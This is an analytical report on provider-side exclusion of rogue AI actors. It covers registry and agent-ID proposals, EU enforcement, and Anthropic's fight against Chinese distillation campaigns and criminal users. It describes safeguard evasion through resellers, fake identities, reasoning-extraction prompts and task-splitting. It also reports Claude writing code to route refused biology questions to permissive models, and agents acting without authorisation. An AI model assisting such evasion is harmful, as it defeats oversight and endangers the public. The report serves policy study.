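# Whether uncertified or rogue AI actors can be shut out of markets and networks by the providers they depend on

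## What exclusion by providers means and how its success is measured

Companies routinely turn customers away, often because the law requires it. A bank asks a new client for identity papers before opening an account, an employer checks that an applicant may work in the country, and a web host closes the account of a customer who breaks its terms. Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would extend this practice to AI models and to AI agents, which plan and take actions (browsing, buying, running code) with little human direction. A public or private body would keep a register of models and agents, and the companies whose services an AI system needs, such as model hosts, websites, banks, cloud companies and phone carriers, would refuse any that were not on it. Provider-side access control means such a check or refusal by one of these companies, and a gate is any service that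 applies one.

Exclusion by providers is attractive because a government does not have to find the offender, only the suppliers, which have known addresses and could lose licences or business. But the people most worth excluding are also the least likely to register honestly, and some of them may not need the suppliers at all. A rogue agent, meaning one that acts outside anything a responsible person has authorised, will not register either. So the main question about any such scheme is what happens to actors who ignore it.

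### Registration, the duty to verify and the off-switch

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, sets out a version that leans heavily on legal compulsion. Her starting point is that a state cannot regulate what it cannot see. The United States keeps registers of cars, medical devices, pesticides and securities offerings, but none of AI models. (China has registers for algorithms and chatbots.)

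Under her scheme, a developer discloses a frontier model, meaning one that goes beyond what officials already understand, to a national registry before deploying it in the country. The entry covers the number of parameters, the computing power and data used in training, where the data came from, the tests the developer has run, and what it knows about the model's capabilities and risks. Only the government sees the entry. The developer does not have to pass any test and is penalized only if the entry is incomplete or fraudulent. When Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly first proposed this in July 2023, they set the threshold just above OpenAI's GPT-4, then the largest model available.

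The register gets its force from a duty on buyers. A business that buys a model or its services would face a penalty for failing to verify that the model's registration is valid, much as employers and banks already face penalties for failing to check the status of workers and companies. Hadfield expects this duty to spread monitoring across every commercial customer, so the state needs fewer inspectors. She also expects it to make foreign developers register, because their customers inside the country could not lawfully buy from them otherwise.

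Revocation then requires little extra work. If the authority suspends a registration, every customer must stop using the model, so registration works as what Hadfield calls an "off-switch". A customer who checked the register only when signing the contract would not learn of a later suspension, so the customer's software has to query the register continually, perhaps at every call to the model. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, should also have to check.

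For agents, the register initially serves a different purpose. It ties each agent to an accountable person or company on whom an injured party can serve legal papers. But it is enforced in the same way. The law requires anyone who deals with an agent to verify its registration, and the authority can revoke the registration of an agent that breaks the rules or lacks the required training.

Registering a model, in this sense, does not certify it. Certification is a finding that a model, agent or company meets a standard, and Hadfield has a separate plan for it, developed with Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments set the outcomes they want, license competing private regulators to achieve them, and require AI companies to buy those regulators' services. The plan works only if the government can spot a lax regulator.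 Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe a discouraging precedent. The company TRUSTe, later TrustArc, sold privacy certificates to websites and often carried out no checks. A certificate that is easy to get will appeal most to those with something to hide, and work by Benjamin Edelman, which they cite, found in 2009 that websites with the certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without it.

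### Optional checks

Chan and colleagues, who include Hadfield, describe a similar system with three parts and much less compulsion. Identity binding authenticates a person or company and links that identity to an agent or its actions. Certification makes, verifies and revokes claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how it handles sensitive data. An agent ID uniquely identifies one running instance of an agent, and the certificates and bound identity can be attached to it. They compare the effect to a browser flagging websites that lack a secure connection, a warning that visitors can ignore. They concede that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them.

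Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) proposed a more concrete design in August, after a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and industry. An agent registers with a third-party registry, which ties it to its principal (the legal person responsible for it) and issues a pseudonymous identifier. Like a number plate, the identifier reveals nothing to a stranger, but the registry can trace it to the principal when someone has a reason to ask. The registry also holds an agent profile, which lists the principal, the underlying model and the evaluations it has undergone, what the agent may do and who approved it, and further details that depend on the trade. A counterparty can ignore identity altogether, confirm only that an identifier exists, or query parts of the profile. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive data and release it through legal process if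 the agent caused harm. According to Hadfield and colleagues, none of this needs a new law or government body.

An optional check is easy to adopt, but it lets a company serve an agent without an identifier whenever doing so is profitable. Suppose such an agent approaches a cloud company. The company would earn a margin *m*, but with probability *q* the deal goes wrong and the company itself suffers a loss *L*. If it cares only about profit, it serves the agent whenever *m* is greater than *qL*. This comparison leaves out harm to anyone else, so the company still collects its rent if the agent uses the machines to attack a hospital.

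A duty to verify adds an expected penalty, *rF*, where *F* is the penalty for failing to check and *r* is the chance that the authority finds out. The company now serves the agent only if *m* is greater than *qL* + *rF*. If *rF* is large enough, even a company that does not care how its customers behave will refuse the agent. Without that penalty, the check keeps out only agents that companies would have refused anyway.

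The August design is still useful because it is mainly for tracing, and an identifier that leads back to a principal is worth having after an accident even if it was never required for access. Hadfield and colleagues also say that agents could be required to provide more information before they open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials, and they discuss limits on agents' access to money. But the architecture does not itself provide anyone to impose such requirements. Hadfield's own paper adds in a footnote that private identity regimes can manage relations only among their members and the parties to a transaction, so protecting third parties requires a public register.

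Another weakness of both compulsory and optional schemes is that a provider must be able to tell when it is dealing with an agent. Chan and colleagues point out that a service that handles both agents and ordinary software will struggle to demand IDs, because ordinary programs have none. It could use CAPTCHA-like tests instead, but these help only as long as agents behave differently from people and from other bots. An agent that passes for a human customer would not be asked for an ID.

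*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed roughly 80 sources and found no single standard that covers the whole life of an agent's identity. According to survey figures it cites, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. Shared keys are poorly suited to revocation because withdrawing one cuts off every agent that uses it, including well-behaved ones.

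### What the law provides now

The United States has neither a register of AI models nor a federal law on AI identity. In the European Union, by contrast, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and many agents. Under *Article 93*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission may ask the provider of such a model to meet its obligations, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before any such request, the Commission's AI Office may open a dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers binding.

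The AI Act uses "provider" for the company that puts a model on the market, whereas in provider-side access control the providers are the companies whose services an actor needs. Article 93 applies only to the company that markets the model and places no duty on its customers, bank or cloud host. It is therefore suited to a company with European revenue and a European address, but gives regulators no leverage over an unknown person who runs a model under a false name.

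The Commission has apparently never used its power to restrict, withdraw or recall models. On 11 September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI companies' agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it could do so "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). So far, the Commission has only requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Such requests come before formal proceedings, and the next step is an evaluation of the model by the AI Office.

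In late November the Commission was still at the lowest step of enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their safety incidents, and that campaigners were urging EU leaders to follow up with every measure the Act allows, up to removal from the market. No restriction, withdrawal or recall had become public by early December.

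EU law also has something closer to Hadfield's register, though it covers high-risk AI systems and not general-purpose models. If a company fails to enter a high-risk system in the EU database, the national authority sets a deadline and can then restrict, prohibit, recall or withdraw the system, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 83*. But the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). So there is no record yet of how well legally excluding an AI model works, and the evidence has to come from companies that shut someone out on their own initiative or under older laws on other subjects.

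### What an excluded actor can do

An actor that a provider turns away can fake a credential, steal one, find a provider that does not check credentials, or find a way to operate without a provider. The remedies differ, so it matters which of these the actor does.

Faking a credential includes both forging one and obtaining a genuine one with false information. Cryptographic signatures make forgery hard, but they don't detect false information, because the registry signs whatever it has accepted. A registry can therefore be no more reliable than its know-your-customer check, which verifies who the applicant is. TRUSTe is an example of how poorly applicants can be vetted.

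A stolen credential is still genuine, so a check that is working correctly will admit the thief, and the register will attribute the thief's actions to the victim. The defence is to notice a change in behaviour and revoke the credential quickly, but this also locks out the rightful owner until a replacement arrives. AI agents add a further complication because, unlike passport holders, they can exist in many identical copies. Hadfield and colleagues accept that an identity protocol would have to track which agent descends from which.

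An actor can also look for a provider that doesn't ask for credentials. This may be a foreign company that the duty to verify doesn't reach, a small company with no compliance staff, or one that specializes in serving customers whom others refuse. It may also be an intermediary that buys access in its own name and resells it. Finding such a provider is often the option that takes the excluded actor the least work.

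Needing no provider is the most complete way to escape exclusion, and probably the rarest in its pure form. When someone runs a model privately, on their own or rented machines, no model company can see the use or stop it. But the operator still needs a network connection, perhaps a cloud company, and usually some way of getting paid. Hadfield and colleagues worry about AIs with no human principal that run themselves on poorly monitored infrastructure. These would be harder to trace than the OpenAI agents that attacked the model host Hugging Face in July 2026, but they would still depend on somebody's infrastructure. Most actors who escape one provider's checks will still depend on other providers, and whether those providers check anything varies by case.

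### Two claims and seven measures

The claim that exclusion works can mean that the excluded actor cannot operate (the strong claim) or that it operates later, at smaller scale or at higher cost (the weak claim). Hadfield's term "off-switch" suggests the strong claim, which may be true of a commercial model with law-abiding customers. About agents, she claims only that revocation shuts off their economic value. Losing that value is a threat to an owner who wants to trade with registered businesses, but it matters much less to someone who wants to do damage and does not care about the income.

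A single actor who comes back refutes the strong claim. The weak claim is a matter of degree, and it can be true even when the effect is too small to matter. How large the effect must be depends on the harm. A modest rise in costs may end a fraud that runs on thin margins. If the danger is a single irreversible act, a two-week delay only postpones it, unless someone uses the time to prepare.

Seven measures help to tell the claims apart.

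| Measure | What it is | Why it misleads on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of gates | The share of providers able to meet the actor's need that apply the check | One willing provider with spare capacity can serve everyone the others refuse |
| Detection rate | The share of excluded actors arriving at a gate that the gate recognises | Providers know whom they caught and seldom whom they missed |
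| Cost of a new identity | The money and work it takes to get another account or credential that passes | The price drops once somebody sells identities in bulk |
| Time until return | The time from exclusion to the same actor's next activity | Nobody records a return under a name that nobody has linked to the old one |
| Displacement | The share of the stopped activity that moves to another provider, identity or technology | It usually lands where the excluding provider cannot see it |
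| Change in harm | The harm after the exclusion compared with the harm that would have occurred without it | It needs a comparison group or a reliable earlier trend |
| False exclusions | The share of legitimate users or agents that the gate refuses | Many of them leave without complaining |

The table leaves out the number of bans, although it is the easiest figure for a company to produce, because it measures the provider's activity rather than its effect. A thousand bans may mean that a thousand people stopped, or that one person came back 999 times. The count rises when detection improves or more offenders turn up, and falls when a gate deters people or staff stop looking. Even an accurate count doesn't show where banned users went next, and a gate that deterred everyone from trying would record no bans. Measuring the effect requires the change in harm or, failing that, displacement and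 the time until banned users return.

False exclusions deserve more attention than they usually get, because they increase with the number of honest users. Suppose a provider screens a million customers, of whom 1,000 should be refused. If its check catches 99% of those and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest, it stops 990 offenders and 9,990 legitimate customers. A provider that loses about ten good customers for each bad one it stops has a strong commercial reason to loosen the check, and if the scheme is optional, it is free to do so.

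### Two invented examples

As a first example, suppose a person banned by an AI company can get a new account for $5 and use it for 400 exchanges a day, each worth $0.02 to them. The account yields $8 a day, so it repays its cost in 15 hours. The buyer loses money if the company closes the account after 10 hours, but if closing it takes a full day, the buyer is $3 ahead and will buy another.

More generally, if an account is worth *v* per day, costs *c* and is banned after *T* days, it earns a net *vT* − *c*. The ban deters abuse only if *T* is less than *c*/*v*, so a company can either detect abuse faster or make accounts more expensive. At $8 per day, an account must cost more than $8 if the company takes a day to detect abuse, and more than $56 if it takes a week.

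The same numbers support the weak claim, since losing accounts greatly reduces what a user earns from each one. An undisturbed user earns $8 a day once the account has paid for itself. A user who loses an account every day and replaces it at once earns $3 a day, or $1.50 if each replacement takes another day to arrange. But as long as each account makes some profit, the user can make up the loss by holding several at once. Three accounts earning $3 a day each bring in $9, more than the one undisturbed account did.

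The example assumes that every exchange has the same value, that a new account runs at full capacity from the first minute, that the user pays nothing else for labour or model use, that a banned user loses only the account, and that the thousandth account costs no more than the first. Its most important assumption is that the user is doing this for money. Someone who wants a single dangerous answer may get it within minutes, in which case the 15 hours and the $5 don't matter.

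The second example shows how complete exclusion becomes less likely as the number of providers grows. Suppose that each provider an excluded actor might approach refuses with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refuse is about 60% with 10 providers (0.95 to the tenth power) and about 8% with 50. For a 95% chance that all 50 refuse, each would have to refuse about 99.9% of the time.

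This calculation assumes that the actor can try every provider freely, that any one of them can meet the whole need, and that the providers decide independently. The third assumption needs the most attention because Hadfield's register would in effect remove that independence. If all 50 providers follow the same register, they share a single decision, and the chance that all refuse rises back towards 95%. However, a false entry that satisfies one provider will also satisfy the rest.

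Real providers also refuse at different rates, so exclusion can fail even when the average refusal rate is high. If 49 of 50 providers always refuse and one never does, the average is 98%, but anyone who finds that one provider gets in.

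## Chinese AI companies and the ban on using US hosted models

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, refuses to serve customers in China. Several Chinese AI companies have used Claude anyway. Anthropic attributes more than 150 million exchanges (each a request and Claude's response) between May and July 2026 to one of them.

In theory, this should be an easy case for provider-side access control. Claude is a hosted model that runs on machines controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners, so nobody can use it without passing an access check. But the excluded companies have money, engineers and a strong commercial reason to regain access.

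### Who is barred and how Anthropic finds them

Anthropic's terms exclude a list of territories that, according to Inc. Russia, includes mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba, North Korea, Venezuela and parts of Africa. A Chinese group can easily get around a territorial rule by buying through a subsidiary abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed this gap in September by also barring any business that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. Anthropic argues that the law in places like China can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the groups that might be affected.

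Anthropic adopted the ownership rule voluntarily. A lawyer quoted in CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities* called it the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company. An Anthropic executive expected it to cost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

The simplest way to enforce such a ban is to check where users connect from and where their payment cards were issued. Both signals are weak, because a virtual private network (VPN) can make a user in Hong Kong appear to be in Singapore, and foreign cards are for sale. Anthropic therefore added identity checks in April 2026, at first for "a few use cases", according to its help page as preserved in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. By September, Anthropic could require a check when an account showed signs of resale or of a connection from an unsupported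 country, and it banned accounts that failed.

Anthropic also looks for patterns across accounts. A prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts that shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of traffic and were active at the same times. This detection works only after the traffic has started, so the actor always gets some data before the ban.

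### Three sets of figures

The Chinese companies wanted Claude mainly for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to companies doing it covertly, at industrial scale, with a model whose owner has refused them. It has published three sets of figures on such campaigns. The June figures come from a letter to US lawmakers described in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), and the September figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

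| Published | Companies | Period | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Not given | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | More than 25,000 | 28.8 million | About 1,150 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | More than 3,500 at the peak | Over 151 million | About 43,000 (unsound) |

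The last column overstates the growth in exchanges per account, which appears to be 60-fold within months, because the September figure divides a three-month total by only the number of accounts in use at the peak. At the peak, 3,500 accounts carried nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 860 each. Alibaba used more accounts than that over the whole campaign. When Anthropic banned its first pool of nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

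The June and September periods also overlap by five weeks, so the two totals should not be added. They are hard to reconcile too. The June figures average 640,000 exchanges a day. If that rate was constant and the count was complete, about 23 million of the 151 million exchanges came before 6 June, and the other 128 million came at roughly 2.3 million a day. Anthropic has not published enough to show whether Alibaba's traffic more than tripled in June or the June count left out much of it.

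For the other companies, the number of exchanges per account varies widely. Zhipu, which operates abroad as Z.ai, ran 770,609 exchanges through 273 accounts over ten days in June, or about 280 per account per day. Moonshot spread almost 300,000 requests over 5,380 accounts, also over ten days, or about 6 per account per day. The ratio depends mostly on how many accounts an operator chooses to spread its traffic across, so it is a poor guide to how much the ban restricts these companies.

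Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February and named all three again in September. In February it attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, and in September it attributed over 12.1 million to the company from just 14 days in July. Moonshot's total rose from 3.4 million to more than 23 million. According to Anthropic, MiniMax had set up a reseller of US models through a shell company that does not disclose its owner. If Anthropic's attributions are right, the strong claim that an excluded actor cannot operate is false in this case.

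### Whether the figures can be trusted

All these numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies, wants the US government to penalize them, and filed to sell shares to the public in October. Nobody outside Anthropic has published a check of its counts, and an outsider would need its logs to do so.

The US government has backed the general accusation. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made the same charge jointly in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory to industry. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and say they drew on variants of GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. This is some corroboration, since it involves models from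 three other US companies. But the advisory gives the total only as billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) across millions of exchanges, so it doesn't confirm any of Anthropic's counts.

Its dates are also imprecise. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day, in a statement that the National Law Review translated in full. The ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, including US companies that distill Chinese models. It accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect private commercial interests and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. It also objected to the ban, saying some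 US companies abuse their competitive advantage by writing broad geographical restrictions into their user agreements.

The ministry has a point about distillation in general, and its complaint of a double standard is at least arguable. But it did not address the specific claims about false identities and stolen payment cards, which would be fraud whatever one thinks of distillation, or offer evidence that the traffic came from someone else. The attributions are probably right in broad terms, given the details Anthropic describes, such as tracing some accounts to named researchers at DeepSeek. The exact counts are much less certain.

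### The reseller market

The Chinese companies mostly use reseller proxies rather than opening accounts themselves. These proxies, known in China as "transfer stations", buy access to a hosted model and resell it while hiding the end user. Uren, drawing on a profile by Zilan Qian for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes a supply chain of specialized firms. Some open accounts, others provide foreign phone numbers or handle payments, and others get past identity checks, if necessary by recruiting real people in poor countries to pass them.

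Most of the resellers' customers are not AI companies but students, professors, programmers, hobbyists and others who want a better model than they can buy legally. This demand keeps the resellers in business whether or not anyone is distilling, and it lets distillers hide their requests among everyone else's. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests.

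Banning one account leaves the network with its customers, suppliers and other accounts, so it sends the next request through another account. Anthropic calls such a network a "hydra cluster" and notes that these networks also reach Claude through third-party cloud platforms, so they can't be cut off at a single point. The agencies describe software that automatically switches routes when one is blocked. Networks also share customers. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

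A simple calculation shows what bans can and cannot do to such a network. Suppose it needs 20,000 working accounts and each survives for 20 days on average. It then has to open 1,000 accounts a day to stand still. If Anthropic gets twice as fast at finding them, the network has to open 2,000 a day and its account costs double. The bans have become more effective in a real sense, but the end user notices nothing as long as the network can find the extra accounts. Service gets worse only when the supply runs short. Anthropic can bring that about by catching accounts sooner or by making them harder to open, and the two multiply. (The calculation assumes that all accounts carry the same traffic and that Anthropic does not find many of them at once, as it did with Alibaba's first pool.)

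The supply of resold access to Claude seems ample so far. Chinese users pay as much as 70% to 90% below Anthropic's official prices, according to Uren. Resellers can afford this because they collect free credits meant for new customers, split one subscription among many users, and sell customers' conversations to companies that want training data. Some charge for a frontier model but supply a cheaper one. Resellers also use stolen cards and API keys, which leaves other people paying part of the cost.

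Reselling also defeats know-your-customer checks, even perfect ones, because the person who passed the check is not the person using the model. Anthropic found one reseller account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. One of them used it to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, at a state-associated laboratory.

Some excluded users apparently got access to Claude without looking for a reseller or knowing they were using it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its responses as if their own models had written them. These customers included a user who was probably affiliated with the Chinese army and an IT operator working with data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry. Anthropic's regional rule exists partly to keep such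 users out.

A company can also distill a model without having its own account. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's Claude conversations from data vendors. Anthropic can ban the account that produced a transcript, but it cannot recall the transcript.

### What Anthropic gained

The first gain was that Anthropic could attribute a set of accounts to the organisation behind them. It did this by matching network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The metadata in Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation before acting, so that it can ban the whole set of accounts at once instead of one at a time.

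Anthropic also caught MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic got an unusually close view of how distillation proceeds, but it does not claim to have prevented the release of MiniMax's model.

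Anthropic has shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Sharing them matters because a distiller can use any good model. The three agencies recommend that companies compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and the services that route requests between them. They also suggest that each company watch for signs such as new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage or subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could generate.

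Identifying those responsible helps only if someone can act on it. Anthropic pointed out in its June letter that Alibaba has shares listed in New York and operates in the United States, so it could be punished there. But according to Uren, the US government had already held off adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to a trade blacklist to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. He thinks action against particular companies is more promising than disrupting the reseller market, but doubts it will happen.

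### Whether the ban at least slowed them down

Exclusion very likely hampers an actor at least to some degree. Companies that could buy openly would not need thousands of accounts, residential proxies and software to spread the traffic. Alibaba lost almost 5,000 accounts in one ban and had to have another pool ready.

There is no sign that the bans had a large effect. Anthropic says Alibaba moved its traffic "quickly", and the measured volume of distillation rose through 2026. The volume might have grown even faster without the bans, and Anthropic has also become better at detecting distillation, which could explain some of the rise. But there is no comparison group, and nobody has estimated what the Chinese companies would have done with open access.

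Anthropic's own research further undermines the weak claim. The company found that distillation can significantly improve skills such as coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If so, the companies already had more than they needed for a useful result, and a ban that halved their traffic might have changed little. Anthropic would have to cut the number of exchanges below the minimum needed for such gains, and it has not said what that minimum is.

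The clearest effect came from a different kind of defence, the safeguards on the model itself. Zhipu tried to extract the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards in that field than Anthropic's earlier models, but gave up when the safeguards degraded the results. Its employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another US company's top model, expressly because they considered the safeguards there weaker. Such displacement helps only if the second choice is a good deal worse.

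Such safeguards make each exchange less valuable to distillers instead of making each account more costly, as a ban does. Claude's step-by-step reasoning is especially useful for training, so Anthropic now returns a summary of it. With Fable 5.1, it also stopped new accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation to expose the reasoning. Distillers have found ways around some of these measures. One company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Claude withheld its reasoning in the vast majority, but a few techniques worked, and the company built a larger campaign on them. The agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers. A legitimate customer wrongly suspected of distilling would then get worse answers without knowing it.

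All the campaigns Anthropic found targeted models that anyone could sign up for. It had seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it offers only to selected customers, though it can report only the attempts it noticed. Restricting access to known customers is much easier to enforce than admitting everyone except known offenders, but it also excludes nearly everyone who would have used the model well.

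### Revenue from the people it bans

Enforcement also costs Anthropic money. Anthropic estimates in its share offering prospectus that customers it identified as violating its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports from the amended filing of 2 November that revenue for the period was $33.242 billion, so these customers paid between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion. Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) makes the same calculation and adds that payments count as revenue until Anthropic restricts or ends the customer's access.

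The estimate covers every kind of violation, including crime, and not just Chinese users. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says rival AI companies training on Claude's responses probably account for part of it. The estimate excludes customers Anthropic never caught.

Still, the sum is several times what Anthropic's executive expected the ownership rule to cost in 2025, and it gives the company a reason to be slow to enforce the rule. In the notation of the previous section, *m* is large and immediate, while most of the harm from distillation falls on the company later or on other people. But Anthropic has a direct interest in stopping competitors from copying its models, which many providers in other cases lack. It warns investors that stricter enforcement may reduce growth, but does not say by how much.

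### Ordinary users caught by the ban

On 1 October 2026, users in Hong Kong who had reached Claude through VPNs for months found their accounts disabled, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in CNews' *Россиянам приготовиться. Claude массово блокирует пользователей за использование VPN* (2026). Anthropic's emails cited "suspicious signals". The company had announced no new VPN policy, but the newspaper interpreted the sudden rise in bans as a deliberate tightening of the existing regional rule and linked it to the distillation dispute.

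CNews found no comparable number of complaints from Russia, but Inc. Russia reported mass bans there starting the same day. According to Inc. Russia, the banned users included subscribers who paid $200 a month and had used the same foreign network address for more than a year. Those affected also included a product director for an AI agent at the Russian bank Sber, who published the letter he received. Anthropic has not said how many accounts it closed.

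Whether these were false exclusions depends on the standard. Anthropic excludes Hong Kong and Russia, so the bans were correct under its rules. But if the aim is to keep Claude away from rival AI companies and hostile governments, a hobbyist in Hong Kong is not an intended target. He is also easier to catch than Alibaba, because he has one account, one card and a stable address, with no replacements. A stricter location check will therefore remove many people like him before it hinders a reseller, and some of them will then buy access from resellers.

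Other bans look like mistakes. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a history of the bans, describes a user in mainland China who hid his location for over a year, at first writing to Claude only in English. Anthropic closed his account because its system classified him as under 18. Around the same time, Claude gained a simplified Chinese interface, and its payment page began to offer UnionPay, the Chinese card network.

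Appeals give a rough idea of how often Anthropic reverses its bans. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3%. In the first half of 2026, according to 袁, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or nearly 11%. The threefold rise in the success rate suggests that the newer methods make more mistakes, although Anthropic may also have become more lenient. The 42,000 overturned bans are fewer than 0.4% of the total, but this is only a minimum estimate of the error rate. Resellers with bulk accounts and honest users who have found another chatbot both have little reason to appeal. The figures also cover bans for all reasons, not just regional restrictions.

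Anthropic restated its rules in a policy that took effect on 12 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that access depends on where a user lives and who controls a company. Some users lost their accounts after showing a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs. A passport proves citizenship, which is not one of the policy's criteria, and does not reliably show where its holder lives.

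### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most powerful models, citing security concerns. The order initially barred foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic responded by suspending access for all customers, including Americans, according to a summary of the company's prospectus in *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026).

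An order based on nationality is very hard for a hosted service to carry out. The usual signals show roughly where a user is, but they don't distinguish a French engineer in Boston from her American colleague, and a business customer may have thousands of employees on one contract. Without a reliable record of citizenship, a provider can be sure of excluding all foreigners only by shutting off the service for everyone.

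The suspension lasted about two weeks. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls, and it then redeployed the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on X, writing that the government had spent the two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic warns investors that similar restrictions could return, last longer or cover other models. It also acknowledges that its compliance measures have not always worked and that third parties have circumvented its controls.

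The controls did less to prevent Chinese distillation than Uren suggests. Uren thinks they would probably have prevented it, though only because they stopped everyone from using the models. But Alibaba's campaign, which ran from May to July, targeted Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which the order did not cover. For the two models it did cover, the order shut out all legitimate users as well, and the protection lasted only until access returned. On 3 July, Uren bet that resellers were already working to offer Fable to their Chinese customers. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI reported that Moonshot had extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

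## Criminal users, account bans and stolen credentials

Thieves, fraudsters and spies also use hosted AI models, and providers try to remove them. Providers have less time to stop these users than they have to stop the Chinese AI companies. A company distilling Claude needs millions of exchanges, so every account it loses hinders it, but a hacker may get what he wants in an afternoon.

### How a provider finds a malicious user

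Much of the work starts with classifiers, automated filters that flag or block requests that look dangerous. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity, and a military institute was to host the work. The classifier had stopped every exchange, but the combination of this research and a military host worried Anthropic enough to investigate. It traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported countries access to AI models by routing their traffic through the United States.

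Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and passed its findings to the affected AI companies and to governments. A provider can do little more on its own authority. But the platform's operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Its customers also kept reaching Claude through partners with a "zero data retention" arrangement, which leaves no stored conversations to inspect. The operator then changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this after being told that the problem was excessive refusals.

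Classifiers are weaker when no single message looks wrong. One Iranian malware developer had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, but had more success after splitting the work into small tasks that each resembled ordinary web development. Human investigators can connect such fragments, but they sometimes need outside help. Anthropic first found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner.

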